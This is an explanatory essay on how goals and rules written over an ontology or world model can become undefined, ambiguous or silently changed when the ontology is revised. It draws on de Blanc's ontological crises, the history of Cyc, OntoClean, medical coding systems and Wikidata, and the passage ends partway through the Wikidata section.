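# Goals defined over a fixed world model: lessons from large hand-built ontologies

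## How a goal can lose its meaning when the world model is revised

In computer science, an ontology is an explicit scheme of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Each entry is called a concept. For example, a fish farmer might write a program to look after a pond and give it an ontology of five concepts: pond, animal, fish, eel and frog. In this ontology, eels are a kind of fish, fish and frogs are kinds of animal, and animals live in ponds. The farmer then adds statements that use these concepts, such as that the north pond held 120 fish on Monday. The ontology and the statements together form a knowledge base.

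The program also has to act, and for that it needs a world model, which is whatever an agent uses to represent the possible states of the world and predict the effects of its actions. For the pond, a state could be a pair of numbers, the count of fish *f* and the count of frogs *g*, and the model predicts how the pair will change if the program releases more feed or opens the sluice. The farmer writes the goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every state of the world model. Here the rule is U(*f*, *g*) = 1 if *f* is at least 100, and 0 otherwise. The program then picks the actions that its model predicts will lead to higher utility. U takes in only the two numbers, and only the model connects them to the actual fish and frogs in the pond.

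### The ontological crisis

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) examined what happens to U, for artificial agents in general, when the model is replaced. A programmer can set utilities by hand, state by state, only if the programmer understands the ontology. But an agent that must keep its first ontology forever is not very powerful, so its builders will want it to upgrade. De Blanc points out that after the upgrade the original goal may no longer be well defined, because the programmer wrote it for an ontology that the agent has given up. The agent has to resolve this ontological crisis before it can plan anything. De Blanc uses "ontology" and "model" interchangeably. In the terms used above, the world model changes, and the ontology usually changes with it.

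The old model has a set of states O₀, and the goal is a function U from O₀ to the real numbers. The new model has a different set of states, O₁. U is undefined for members of O₁ until someone translates the goal by restating it in the new concepts. De Blanc sketched an algorithm for doing this automatically.

His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Classical physics explains temperature by the motion of atoms, so the agent's utility function is defined in terms of that motion. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined in quantum physics, and the new model may not represent them at all. In that case, the utility function still takes atomic motion as its input, but the model no longer provides it.

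Physicists went through the same change of theory and kept using thermometers. They knew what they wanted temperature for, so they could look for a definition that works in both theories, and they have one in terms of energy and entropy. The agent in the example has only the old definition. People's goals can lose their meaning too. The online forum LessWrong's entry on the term describes a believer who loses faith in God, finds that motives built on that belief no longer make sense, and has to reconstruct a set of preferences.

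### Undefined, ambiguous, or quietly different

Back at the pond, a new model can upset the farmer's goal in at least three ways.

The goal can become undefined. Suppose the farmer buys a better forecasting model that represents a pond only by its dissolved oxygen and its total living mass in kilograms. U is calculated from the number of fish, which the new model doesn't include, so the program has nothing to maximise. The temperature example is another case of this. The farmer could propose a substitute, say 50 kilograms of living mass in place of 100 fish, but frogs and pondweed have mass too, so the farmer would have to decide whether that was close enough.

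A goal can also become ambiguous. This time the new model replaces the single fish count with separate counts for adults and fry (newly hatched young), since the two eat different food. The farmer's goal of 100 fish could now mean 100 adults or 100 fish of any age. A pond with 60 adults and 70 fry has a utility of 0 on the first reading and 1 on the second. The old model can't settle which is right, because each of its states had one number for fish, and the farmer may never have thought about fry. De Blanc gives a similar example, in which an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions discovers that there are five. De Blanc thinks the right end is still the natural reading, but allows that, on a more strained reading, the agent might stop one step short of it because the corridor is longer than expected.

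In the remaining case, the goal stays well defined but refers to something different. Suppose a trade body maintains the farmer's ontology and moves eel from under fish to directly under animal because buyers price eels separately. The utility function still gives a 1 or a 0 for every state. But a pond with 90 other fish and 20 eels, which scored 1 before the revision, now scores 0, so the program starts buying fish even though the pond hasn't changed.

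This last case is not strictly an ontological crisis, since the goal has a definite value everywhere, and that makes it the hardest of the three to catch. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 University of Tartu thesis, proposes a stricter standard, which is that a change in a system's ontology should not change the effect of its goal. All three ponds fail that test. The thesis also argues that the problem is a family of problems that need different methods. Some come from a change in the level of detail, as with the fry, and others from a change of context. However, an owner may sometimes want a change in ontology to change the goal's effect. If the old concept rested on a mistake about the world, a goal that follows the corrected concept could be closer to what its author wanted.

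### Five ontologies with a long record

De Blanc tested his method on the corridor, which is much simpler than the large model of a working agent. People who build ontologies by hand have much more experience with revision, and most of the evidence here comes from five of their projects.

Cyc is an attempt to write down common sense in logic, by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), it grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Liu judges that it failed, though Lenat's company, Cycorp, did find users for it, including the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*.

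The Gene Ontology describes the functions of the molecules that genes encode, where in the cell those molecules work, and which larger processes they take part in. An international consortium maintains it, and biologists use it to interpret the long lists of genes that their experiments identify. Its concepts are called terms, and a recorded link between a gene product and a term is called an annotation.

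Two of the projects are medical. One is SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for electronic health records that covers diagnoses, procedures, body structures, organisms and drugs (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT Overview*). The organisation behind it, SNOMED International, has 54 members, all government agencies or government-endorsed bodies, and has issued licences to more than 50,000 individuals and organisations (SNOMED International, *Members*). SNOMED International counted over 350,000 active concepts in January 2021.

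The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is much smaller because it is mainly used for counting. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes it, and governments use it to compile statistics on illness and causes of death, and in many places to pay hospitals. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 17,000 diagnostic categories in the current, eleventh revision and says 132 countries are at some stage of adopting it.

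Wikidata is a free, general-purpose knowledge base that volunteers edit. It began in 2012 and holds over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. Wikipedia, voice assistants and travel apps use it for facts such as population figures and dates of birth.

### Rules, statistics and targets that other people wrote

The five projects count as evidence, although none is an agent with a utility function, because people outside them wrote rules, statistics and targets using the projects' concepts, and then the concepts changed. The farmer is in the same position when the trade body moves the eels.

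Revisions to an ontology can be large. The Gene Ontology Consortium (2025) reported in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* that the Gene Ontology gained 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total, over the three years to July 2025, leaving 39,906. By March 2026 it had 38,560, according to the consortium's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026). The consortium warns that such changes may alter the results of analyses that use the ontology, and asks biologists to cite the exact release they used.

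In the 1950s, the seventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) moved stroke to the diseases of the circulatory system, on the reasoning that a stroke is a condition of the blood vessels. The World Federation of Neurology (2017) complains that this skewed the statistics for six decades, given some 15 million strokes a year. "Skewed" is a partisan word, since the neurologists wanted stroke classed as a disease of the nervous system. The World Stroke Organization's *ICD-11 is now officially in effect* explains that ICD-11 puts it there. Whichever classification is right, the move changes the count under "Deaths from diseases of the nervous system", a heading in both ICD-10 and ICD-11. A health ministry that had promised to reduce that number would see it jump on adopting ICD-11, even though nobody was any sicker.

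This problem has arisen with official targets. Healthy People 2010, a set of US national health goals for the decade, included a target of 159.9 cancer deaths per 100,000 people, against a starting figure of 202.4. The country then switched its death statistics from the ICD-9 classification to ICD-10, and the CDC, the US public health agency, revised the starting figure to 200.8 and the target to 158.6. The goal could be read as a particular death rate or as a particular reduction. The agency kept the reduction, setting both targets 21 percent below their starting figures. For a group of chronic lung diseases, the CDC raised the target from 60.0 to 62.3 deaths per 100,000. The revised starting figures also use data from 1999 instead of 1998, so the shifts may partly reflect real changes in mortality as well as the new classification.

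Rules written over SNOMED CT have a similar weakness. A hospital can define "patients with diabetes" by a fixed list of codes, but *SNOMED CT Concept Hierarchies for Computable Clinical Phenotypes* points out that such lists are brittle because a new version of the terminology may add concepts that the list lacks. If the hospital instead defines the group as everything under a general concept, the group changes whenever an editor rearranges the hierarchy. Researchers in a network of 544 data sources across 54 countries told Ostropolets, Korsik and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*, that the same saved definition gives them different sets of codes under different versions.

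At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one such fault lasted more than three years. The hospital's software had a rule that reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Existing patients kept the old code, so the number of reminders fell slowly, with no obvious sign of a fault. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that one of them found the failure by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the reminder to others. They estimate that 9,774 reminders never appeared, though several could have been for the same patient.

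The code was the hospital's own and not from any of the five projects, but the mechanism is the same. The case also makes the distinction in the pond example less clear. The concept in the rule no longer existed for new patients, so the rule should have been undefined. In practice, a rule that finds no match does nothing, which is also what it does when nothing is wrong. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 18 reported malfunctions connected with changes in data codes or fields, though the sample was not representative.

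Revision is not the only problem in these histories. Another is ambiguity, which can exist before any revision. In the vocabulary that Ostropolets and colleagues studied, glaucoma appears both as a diagnosis and as an answer to a survey question, so a researcher who wants "patients with glaucoma" has to decide whether a person's own report is enough. The third problem is growth of scope. Users keep asking for more coverage, and someone must define, check and perhaps later withdraw each added concept.

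Preserving a goal's meaning through these revisions takes several steps, roughly in order. The farmer would first choose the goal's concepts (fish, or saleable kilograms?) and decide what they include, such as whether fry and eels count. The farmer would then choose the model's scope, since a model of one pond is easier to keep consistent than a model of the whole valley. When the ontology changes, someone has to record what changed and when, translate the goal into the new concepts, and test the result on ponds where the right answer is already known. The farmer might also try to avoid translation altogether, by keeping the old model or by stating the goal in terms that no revision is likely to affect.

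## Choosing the concepts: what the builders of Cyc had to rebuild

A goal written for a program has to use the concepts available at the time. In the mid-1980s, a goal for Cyc would have used concepts that Lenat's team was still assembling, and by 1990 the team had rebuilt or thrown out a good part of them. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha described the changes in *CYC: A Midterm Report* (1990), and Lenat reviewed the technical lessons again in *CYC* (1995). These are the builders' own accounts, but they consist largely of admissions that early choices had failed, which people have little reason to invent.

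### From frames to logic

The first version of Cyc stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is a record about one concept, with named slots for the facts about it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, give the example of a frame for irrigating, in which the slot "transportee" holds Water, "destination" holds Ground, and "recipients" holds Plants. A slot links the frame's subject to a value, so frames suit facts that relate two things.

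Many facts relate more than two things. When the team wanted to enter the sentence "Grebes have small wings" (grebes are water birds), they found six possible meanings. For instance, the wings might be small in absolute terms, small compared with those of other water birds, or small for the grebe's body. In the article they were working from, the sentence had a more complicated meaning, that a grebe's wings are smaller relative to its body than a typical water bird's. The team made six kinds of slot, one for each meaning. Each slot had to relate a bird, a part of the bird, a measure and a value, so the entry packed "wings", "size" and "small" together.

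By 1995 Lenat had a list of things that frames handled awkwardly. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three cities. "Every married person married someone" asserts that a spouse exists without naming one. Beliefs were difficult too, and so were statements about other statements, such as that an expert entered most of the rules about meningitis in 1975. The team therefore moved to a language close to first-order logic, which can relate any number of things and has symbols for "every" and "some". The sentence about marriage becomes

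∀x (Married(x) → ∃y MarriedTo(x, y)),

which reads: for every x, if x is married, then there is some y whom x married.

The choice of language affects which goals people can write. Suppose a clinic wants every patient to have a nurse looking after them, no matter which one. Someone who thinks in frames might write that the "nurse" slot of every patient's frame must have a value. But that goal is about the records, so a program could meet it by entering the name of a nurse who had gone home.

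Ordinary first-order logic treats every statement as true without exception, but most common-sense knowledge has exceptions. For example, people can usually see each other's noses, but not in the dark, and they usually can't see each other's hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore came to treat most statements as defaults, which hold unless something overrides them. The team later used microtheories to tie statements to the settings in which they hold. Lenat and Guha estimated that about 5 percent of the knowledge in Cyc held without exception, and that only about 1 percent of that was definitional, or true because of what the words mean.

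This is discouraging for anyone who has to translate a goal. When a concept disappears, the easiest repair is to replace it with its definition, as physicists could with temperature, but by this estimate Cyc had very few definitions. The figure is the builders' own and covers everyday knowledge. An ontology of tax law or geometry would probably have a larger share of definitions.

### Certainty factors

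Originally each statement in Cyc also had a certainty factor, a number for how much confidence to place in it. The program used these numbers to choose between conflicting rules, but people had to make the numbers up.

Suppose someone rates one rule 95 out of 100 and a rival rule 94, but the true frequencies are 94.4 and 94.6. Each guess is off by only 0.6 of a point, which is more accurate than anyone could expect. Yet the program chooses the wrong rule, because when the rules conflict it simply chooses the one with the higher number.

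A second difficulty is that any number can be compared with any other. If a colleague working on an unrelated subject assigns 94.5 to a rule about lunch, the program ranks it below the first rule and above the second, though nobody considered how lunch compares with either. Lenat describes how builders of such systems adjust the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule override another. He writes that the scheme becomes unmanageable when dozens of people make up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

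The team dropped the numbers except where real statistics existed. Each statement was now true by default, and anyone who meant that one statement was less likely than another entered that comparison as a further statement. To settle a question, Cyc collected the arguments for and against and compared them. The change lost very little knowledge, because most of the numbers had only recorded a few comparisons that somebody had in mind, and the new scheme could record those directly.

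### Knowledge mixed up with the program

In the 1985 design, the knowledge base also described how the program itself worked. Every kind of slot had its own frame, which recorded details such as what concepts could have that slot and when the program should store its value for reuse. Lenat and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this with a hypothetical medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have this symptom?" and the answer is yes, the patient has it. Cyc could find exceptions to the rule by looking up a slot called "allWaysItFails". The frame for that slot contained instructions for computing its value: list the steps in the action, find the conditions each step requires, and negate them. Asking a question requires that the patient understand it, and answering requires an accurate memory, so Cyc would list misunderstanding and misremembering as possible exceptions.

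The same frames thus contained both facts about conversation and instructions for a particular way of searching. Lenat and Guha report that changes to the inference engine, the part of the program that draws conclusions, forced the team to redo parts of the knowledge base. By 1995, Lenat could describe one level for what Cyc knew and another for how it reasoned efficiently, separate in the code as well as in principle. The builders could then add a shortcut for a common kind of reasoning without restating the facts.

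A goal written at the first level keeps its wording and meaning when someone installs a new engine, but the new engine may change what the program does about the goal. Lenat says the team gave up completeness of inference, so Cyc could fail to draw a conclusion that followed from its own statements. For example, it might fail to infer that a goal had been met.

### Concepts that merged or disappeared

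Cyc at first distinguished an event from the interval of time during which it happened. Lenat and Guha later merged the two, so that a meeting, for example, itself had a start, an end and a duration.

The builders also abolished TypicalPerson. Frames like this were a convenient place to store what is normally true of the members of a class, such as that people have two legs. But a typical person is a strange thing to have in a model of the world, because it has legs but no address, and anyone counting the people in a room has to leave it out. Once Cyc had a language with "every" and defaults, they could state directly that a person has two legs unless there is reason to think otherwise.

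The builders also discovered that Substance and IndividualObject had exactly the same members. A wooden table is an individual object, but it is also a piece of wood, and a lump of peanut butter is an individual object too. Tables and peanut butter do differ. As Lenat's 1995 article points out, half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. But this is a difference between the two kinds, and it doesn't divide individual things into two separate groups.

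Finally, Lenat and Guha declined to break all actions down into a small set of primitive ones, as Roger Schank and other AI researchers had tried to do in the 1970s. Lenat and colleagues had already remarked in 1985 that no list of steps could be the full script of a complicated real action, because the steps could always be broken down further. De Blanc's temperature goal, which depended on atoms, shows the danger of choosing a lowest level of description and defining a goal in its terms.

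### Three goals from 1986

There seems to be no record of goals written in Cyc's early concepts, so the following three are invented. Suppose a clinic adopts Cyc's concepts around 1986 for a program that helps run its waiting room, then switches to the revised concepts in 1990.

The first goal is to call a nurse to any patient for whom the certainty factor of "this patient has an infection" is at least 90. In 1990 Cyc has no such number, so the goal is undefined. The clinic could tell the program to call a nurse whenever Cyc concludes by default that there is an infection, but this might include patients who would have scored 70. Or it could pick a benchmark statement and ask for infections that are more likely than that statement. The old figure of 90 doesn't help it choose the benchmark, because the figure was a guess. Cyc kept real statistics, so it would have kept the 90 if the figure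 had come from clinic records showing that nine in ten patients with those signs were infected.

The second goal is to allow noisy building work in at most two time intervals a day. Suppose a plumber and an electrician both work from nine to ten, and a painter scrapes the walls from two to three. If the 1986 program treats intervals with the same start and end as one interval, it counts two and the goal is met. After the merger, each job is its own interval, so the program counts three and sends someone home, even though the patients would hear noise for the same two hours. The merger would not affect a goal about length, such as finishing the painting in under an hour.

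The third goal is to keep the room at the temperature that TypicalPerson finds comfortable, which the frame gives as 21°C. The 1990 version replaces TypicalPerson with a default that a person is comfortable at 21°C unless something overrides it. Suppose three people are waiting and one of them, who has a fever, wants 25°C. The goal could now mean the temperature that suits a person about whom nothing else is known, most of the people present, or everyone, which may be impossible. In 1986 the author never had to choose among these, because TypicalPerson had a single value. Removing TypicalPerson showed that the goal had never specified which one it meant.

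### OntoClean: testing a concept before using it

The Cyc team learned about its concepts by using them. In 2000 Nicola Guarino and Christopher Welty began to publish a set of tests, later known as OntoClean, that builders can apply to an ontology before using it. *A Formal Ontology of Properties* (Guarino and Welty, 2000) argued that many ontologies are confusing because their builders use the subclass link for different purposes. Strictly, "A is a subclass of B" means that every A must be a B. Builders use the tests to look for subclass links that can't have this meaning.

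One test is whether a concept is rigid, meaning that its instances can't stop being instances of it without ceasing to exist. "Person" is normally rigid. "Student" is the opposite, since any student could stop being one and still exist. "Person" therefore can't be a subclass of "student", because every person would then have to be a student for as long as they existed.

Guarino and Welty's *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* applies this to a less obvious case. Modellers often create a class called "car part" and put "engine" under it, which implies that every engine is a car part. But an engine taken out of a car and put in a boat is still an engine. The modellers only meant that each part of a car is an engine, a wheel or a seat. Their software gave them no way to express "or", so they invented a class instead.

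The identity test is to ask when two things count as the same thing. In a real project, someone proposed making "time interval" a subclass of "time duration". One to two o'clock next Tuesday and two to three o'clock next Wednesday are different intervals, but they have the same duration, one hour. If intervals were durations, these two would be both different and the same. Intervals *have* durations instead. The same test raises a question about Cyc's merger, since two events can happen at exactly the same time. Either Cyc gives each event its own interval, or the merger turns two events into one, which is the ambiguity that affected the clinic's building work.

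The third test, unity, is whether we can tell which parts belong to a thing. We can for an ocean, but an amount of water can be scattered anywhere. So oceans are not a kind of water, though they consist of it. In *An Overview of OntoClean*, Guarino and Welty use the same reasoning to separate physical objects from amounts of matter. They treat a table and the wood in it as two entities, whereas in Cyc a single thing was a member of both Substance and IndividualObject. A goal to keep fewer than fifty things in a storeroom could therefore be met under one scheme but not the other.

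Guarino and Welty stress that OntoClean only helps people see what their choices imply and can't determine which scheme is right. This can help someone stating a goal find an ambiguity before any revision reveals it. Their best example is "country". They first marked it as non-rigid because they thought Prussia still exists but is no longer a country. When they asked what still existed, they realised that they had combined a region of land with a political entity, and that only the region had survived. A goal to preserve Prussia would therefore have been ambiguous from the start.

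There is little evidence that the tests would have saved the Cyc team any trouble. Guarino and Welty's main worked example takes some of its faulty links from existing ontologies, including the 1993 version of Cyc, and they note that later versions of Cyc no longer had those errors. They also quote people from Cyc who attended their tutorial: "You showed why the heuristic choices we adopted were right." This suggests that OntoClean tends to lead to the same choices as long experience. But Guarino and Welty selected both the example and the quotation, and nobody applied the tests to the Cyc of 1986 to see which concepts would have failed.

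Völker, Vrandečić and colleagues (2008), in *AEON*, raised a more basic doubt about whether different people get the same results. They had three experts, one of them from their own team, apply OntoClean to an ontology of 266 general concepts. All three agreed about rigidity for only 46 percent of the concepts, even when "some members could stop belonging" and "all members could stop belonging" counted as the same answer. They agreed about identity for 54.5 percent. Two of the experts called "island" rigid and the third did not, because the tide can turn an island into a peninsula. "Dalai Lama" is harder to label, because to an outsider it is an office that someone is chosen to fill, but in Buddhist belief the Dalai Lama is one being through many lives. Anyone who labels the concept therefore takes a side on a religious question that the ontology's builders may have wanted to avoid.

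The experts spent only four to six hours on work that most of those consulted thought would take more than a week, and Völker and colleagues suspect that they relied on analogies with published examples. Völker and colleagues also had a reason to emphasise how badly people do the labelling, since they were presenting a tool to automate it. Guarino and Welty could reply that they promised only a way to expose disagreement about what "island" means, not a way to prevent it. That is a fair defence for the builders of an ontology, who can discuss the disagreement and settle it, but it is less reassuring if the person who wrote the goal and the person who later revises the ontology have never met.

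### Which concepts to put in a goal

Using only rigid concepts in a goal would not protect it from revisions to the ontology. Guarino and Welty call the rigid concepts of an ontology its backbone, and recommend starting from them when merging two ontologies, as a stable common base. But rigidity is about whether a thing can leave a class, and a revision changes the class itself. An eel can never stop being an eel, yet the trade body in the pond example still reclassified eels so that they no longer counted as fish. Many worthwhile goals also concern temporary roles, such as patient or student, and replacing "patient" with "person" would make a clinic's goal much broader.

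The Cyc record better supports a different rule, which is to avoid concepts that exist to serve the program. Certainty factors helped a program choose between rules, and TypicalPerson gave it somewhere to store defaults. The builders dropped each when they found a better mechanism. "Car part" is the same sort of concept. One way to spot such a concept is to ask whether people who had never seen the program would have any use for it. They would have a use for the concepts of a nurse, an hour and a degree Celsius, but not for a certainty factor of 90. Lenat tells builders that they "must not shrink from making changes, even fundamental changes" if the system's future depends on it. This is sound advice for builders, who want a system that works, so the owner of a goal should assume that they will make such changes.

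We can only infer how much safer other concepts are, because Lenat does not say in either of his accounts how many concepts of each sort survived. The merger changed events and intervals, even though they are ordinary concepts.

Another sensible rule is to prefer concepts that several independent uses rely on, and the builders applied something like it when deciding which concepts to create. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues gave a concept its own frame only if there was something special to say about it. One-legged programmers who love sushi didn't get a frame, because everything known about them followed from their having one leg, being programmers and loving sushi. By 1995 Cyc could refer to liquid nitrogen by combining "liquid form" with "nitrogen", so it needed no separate concept.

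This shows that the builders valued usefulness, but not that useful concepts last longer. Every statement in Cyc had a certainty factor, so certainty factors were about as widely used as a concept could be, yet the builders still dropped them. All those uses belonged to one program, so one decision could end them all. By contrast, doctors, heating engineers and safety inspectors all use degrees Celsius for their own purposes, and an editor who redefined the concept would get objections from each group. Their different uses would also help in translating a goal, because they show what people want the concept for. Cyc's first decade doesn't show how well this works in practice. In 1995 most of the applications that Lenat discussed had not yet started, so hardly anyone outside the project depended on its concepts enough to object to a change.

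## Settling ambiguity: many small theories or one shared scheme

Independent use by several professions doesn't necessarily make a concept safer to put in a goal, because they may mean different things by it. Doctors, lawyers and census-takers all need the concept "person", for example. To a doctor, a person is a human being with a body, but in law a company can be a person too. If a knowledge base serves both doctors and lawyers, a goal such as "no person is harmed" is ambiguous from the start.

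Some ambiguity is only in the words. As Lenat pointed out in 1995, "pen" means an enclosure in "The box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "The pen is in the box". The builders of an ontology can create a concept for each meaning, but a program that reads English still has to work out which one the writer meant.

Other ambiguity comes from unstated assumptions. In *The Dimensions of Context-Space*, Lenat (1998) lists more than twenty behind the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", including that the person is not a baby, has a free hand, isn't running a marathon, and lives after the invention of the umbrella. An editor could add all of these to the rule as conditions, but would then have to do the same for every other rule about going outdoors.

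By 1989 Cyc had more than 100,000 rules, and the team was finding it harder and harder to fit them all into one consistent world. They divided the knowledge base into microtheories, each with its own assumptions. Wikidata's volunteers instead share a single scheme that anyone can edit.

### What a microtheory contains

A microtheory consists of its assumptions and its content, which is the set of statements that hold in it. Each assumption is an implicit condition on every statement, so the builders enter it only once.

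R. V. Guha, who did most of the work of building this mechanism, described it in his 1991 doctoral thesis. He wrote ist(*c*, *p*) to mean that the statement *p* is true in the context *c*. John McCarthy, who had already argued that AI needed a formal notion of context, adopted the notation in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993). In this notation, Cyc's default about seeing noses and its exception in the dark become

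ist(Daylight, people can see each other's noses)

ist(TotalDarkness, nobody can see anything).

They don't contradict each other, because a contradiction would need a statement and its negation in the same context.

Microtheories inherit statements from more general ones. A microtheory of professional baseball inherits from one of baseball, which inherits from one of sporting events. The general microtheory's assumptions should also hold in the specific one, so statements can pass down unchanged unless something in the specific one overrides them. All other microtheories inherit from the base microtheory at the top, so Lenat wanted very little in it.

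In *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc* (2026), a forum discussion that John Sowa started, former Cycorp ontologist Doug Foxvog objects that the company later moved many statements about what kind of thing an individual is into the base microtheory, which he considers a major mistake. He points out that Bilbo Baggins is not a hobbit in all possible worlds. If the base microtheory states that Bilbo is a hobbit, programs that have nothing to do with Tolkien's stories inherit that statement too. Moving a statement can therefore affect a goal even when nobody rewords the statement or the goal.

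### Lifting a statement, and lifting a goal

When neither microtheory inherits from the other, someone has to lift the statement. In their 1990 report, Lenat and Guha gave the example that a person must own a thing before consuming it, which is true only under certain assumptions. Suppose a microtheory about shops contains this rule, *P*, and makes two assumptions: *A*, that nobody steals food or gives it away, and *B*, that the food is fit to eat. A microtheory about family meals also assumes *B*, but not *A*. To lift *P* from the first to the second, the program would:

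1. list the assumptions of the shop microtheory, *A* and *B*;
2. cross off *B*, which the family microtheory shares;
3. add *A* to the rule as a condition, so that ist(Shop, *P*) becomes ist(Family, *A* → *P*);
4. adjust any wording that differs between the two.

The lifted rule is that if nobody steals food or gives it away, people own what they eat. This is true at the family table but not very useful there, because parents give food to their children.

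Step 4 can go wrong without anyone noticing, because Guha's default was that a term means the same thing in both microtheories unless someone has stated otherwise. This default saves a lot of work with words like "Tuesday" but is risky with "person".

Assumptions can also change what a statement is about. Lenat describes a microtheory of infantry combat which assumes that, by default, any person mentioned is male. It might contain the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. Lifting the rule into a microtheory with no assumption about sex or occupation changes it to "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife". If the new microtheory also lets animals or companies perform actions, a rule that assumed everyone was human must add that condition explicitly.

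This works for facts because adding a condition only weakens a statement, so a true statement stays true. But it can ruin a goal. Suppose the infantry microtheory contains the goal "every wounded person gets a medic". Lifting it the same way produces "every wounded male infantry soldier gets a medic", which leaves out wounded women and civilians. Whoever wrote the goal probably didn't mean to exclude them, and may never have thought about them. The rule about wives relied on the assumption that everyone was male, but the goal was only stored alongside that assumption.

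Whoever lifts a goal from one microtheory to another has to know which assumptions it relies on. The Cyc team had trouble with this even for facts. Lenat recommends that most statements in a microtheory rely on most of its assumptions, because an irrelevant assumption can prevent the program from lifting a statement. But he admits that people did very little to write assumptions out. Lifting took so much computing that the team only ever allowed trivial cases, so writing out assumptions brought little immediate reward.

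As a result, Cyc sometimes missed conclusions. If one microtheory held a rule, another held the fact that the rule needed, and a user asked a question in a third, Cyc might be unable to combine the rule and the fact. In a hospital, for instance, the rule might be that a frail patient who falls needs an X-ray, and the fact that a certain frail patient fell last night. A program that failed to combine them would report that every patient who needed an X-ray had received one.

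### Choosing which theory applies

The team used the same approach for subjects on which philosophers have never agreed. Lenat and Guha reported in 1990 that they had tried and failed to build a single theory of space, and had turned to several local ones instead. By 1995 Cyc had several models of time as well. Lenat explained that they wanted a set of microtheories that together covered the common cases. People seem to think in a similar way. A driver can treat a town as a point when planning a route across the country, but not when looking for a parking space there.

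Something must decide which theory to use, a difficulty Lenat and Guha acknowledged. A goal to keep a van inside the town makes no sense if the program is treating the town as a point. One of their rules for choosing was to use Newtonian mechanics at speeds below half the speed of light. This rule causes three problems, even though the case should be easy. Newton's theory and Einstein's both have a concept of speed, and physicists know exactly how the two differ.

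First, the answer jumps at the boundary. Just below half the speed of light, Newton's formula gives a kinetic energy about 19 percent too low. If an object speeds up from 49.9 to 50.1 percent of the speed of light, its true kinetic energy rises by about 1 percent, but the program switches formulas and calculates a rise of about 25 percent. A goal to keep the energy under some limit could fail even though the object's speed had barely changed.

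The right boundary also depends on the purpose. Navigation satellites travel at about 4 kilometres per second, a tiny fraction of the speed of light, yet engineers must correct their clocks for relativity because the system needs such accurate times. For a collision between two cars, Newton's theory is accurate enough. A rule based only on speed ignores how much error the goal allows.

Finally, the program may need a theory in order to find the speed. Suppose two spaceships leave a station in opposite directions, each at 26 percent of the speed of light. In Newtonian mechanics their speed relative to each other is the sum, 52 percent, so the program should use relativity. In relativity, speeds *u* and *v*, as fractions of the speed of light, combine as

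(*u* + *v*) / (1 + *uv*) = 0.52 / 1.0676 ≈ 0.49,

so the program should use Newton. Each theory recommends the other. A designer could fix this by requiring relativity for every measurement of speed, but then the program would have to run the more complicated theory all the time, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

Most of Cyc's microtheories had no number that a switching rule could use, so people had to choose between them. Lenat found that choosing or creating the right microtheory for each new statement distracted the people entering knowledge and took up much of the time that microtheories had saved. Cyc gave wrong answers when they chose carelessly, and they ended up with a few enormous microtheories when they avoided choosing.

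In 1998 Lenat proposed describing each context by its position on twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail. The umbrella rule would then hold for times after the invention of the umbrella and for cultures that use umbrellas in the rain. He expected this to make the choice easier. It breaks one vague question into more definite ones, but someone still has to answer them.

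According to Foxvog, the user of Cyc makes the choice in practice, by creating a microtheory for a project and selecting what it should inherit, such as flat or curved space, and physics with or without relativity. This suits a project that stays in one setting, but it would be harder for a program that moves between settings, because the user would have to foresee them all.

A more general objection comes from linguistics. In *Context as a Spurious Concept*, Hirst (1997) argues that speakers and listeners have a lot of freedom in how they construct the context of a conversation as they go, so no set of predefined contexts and lifting rules can account for it. Hirst distinguishes this from context in a knowledge base, and Cyc's builders could reply that they never meant microtheories to be a theory of conversation. But people usually give their goals in ordinary language. If a hospital manager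 tells a program that no person should be harmed, the program has to interpret the sentence before it can place the goal in any microtheory.

### One scheme that everyone edits

Wikidata has only one scheme, so its users don't have to choose a microtheory, but they can still mean different things by the same terms. Guha, McCool and Fikes (2004) found in *Contexts for the Semantic Web* that two websites publishing data in the same vocabulary can differ subtly in how they use the terms and what they assume. Guha had seen the same problem at Cyc.

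One common error in Wikidata is confusing a class with an instance, which is a particular member of a class. In the farmer's pond, each eel is an instance of the class "eel", and "eel" is a subclass of "fish". Wikidata also allows a class to be an instance of another class, so "eel" can be an instance of "species". But if an editor makes "eel" a *subclass* of "species" instead, every individual eel counts as a species. The farmer could then meet a goal of keeping three species in the pond by keeping three eels.

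*Disjointness Violations in Wikidata* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2024) gives a real example. The metal mercury is an instance of "chemical element" and is itself a class whose instances are physical things, so "chemical element" is a class of classes. Wikidata also listed "chemical element" as a subclass of "concrete object", which would make the class mercury itself a physical object.

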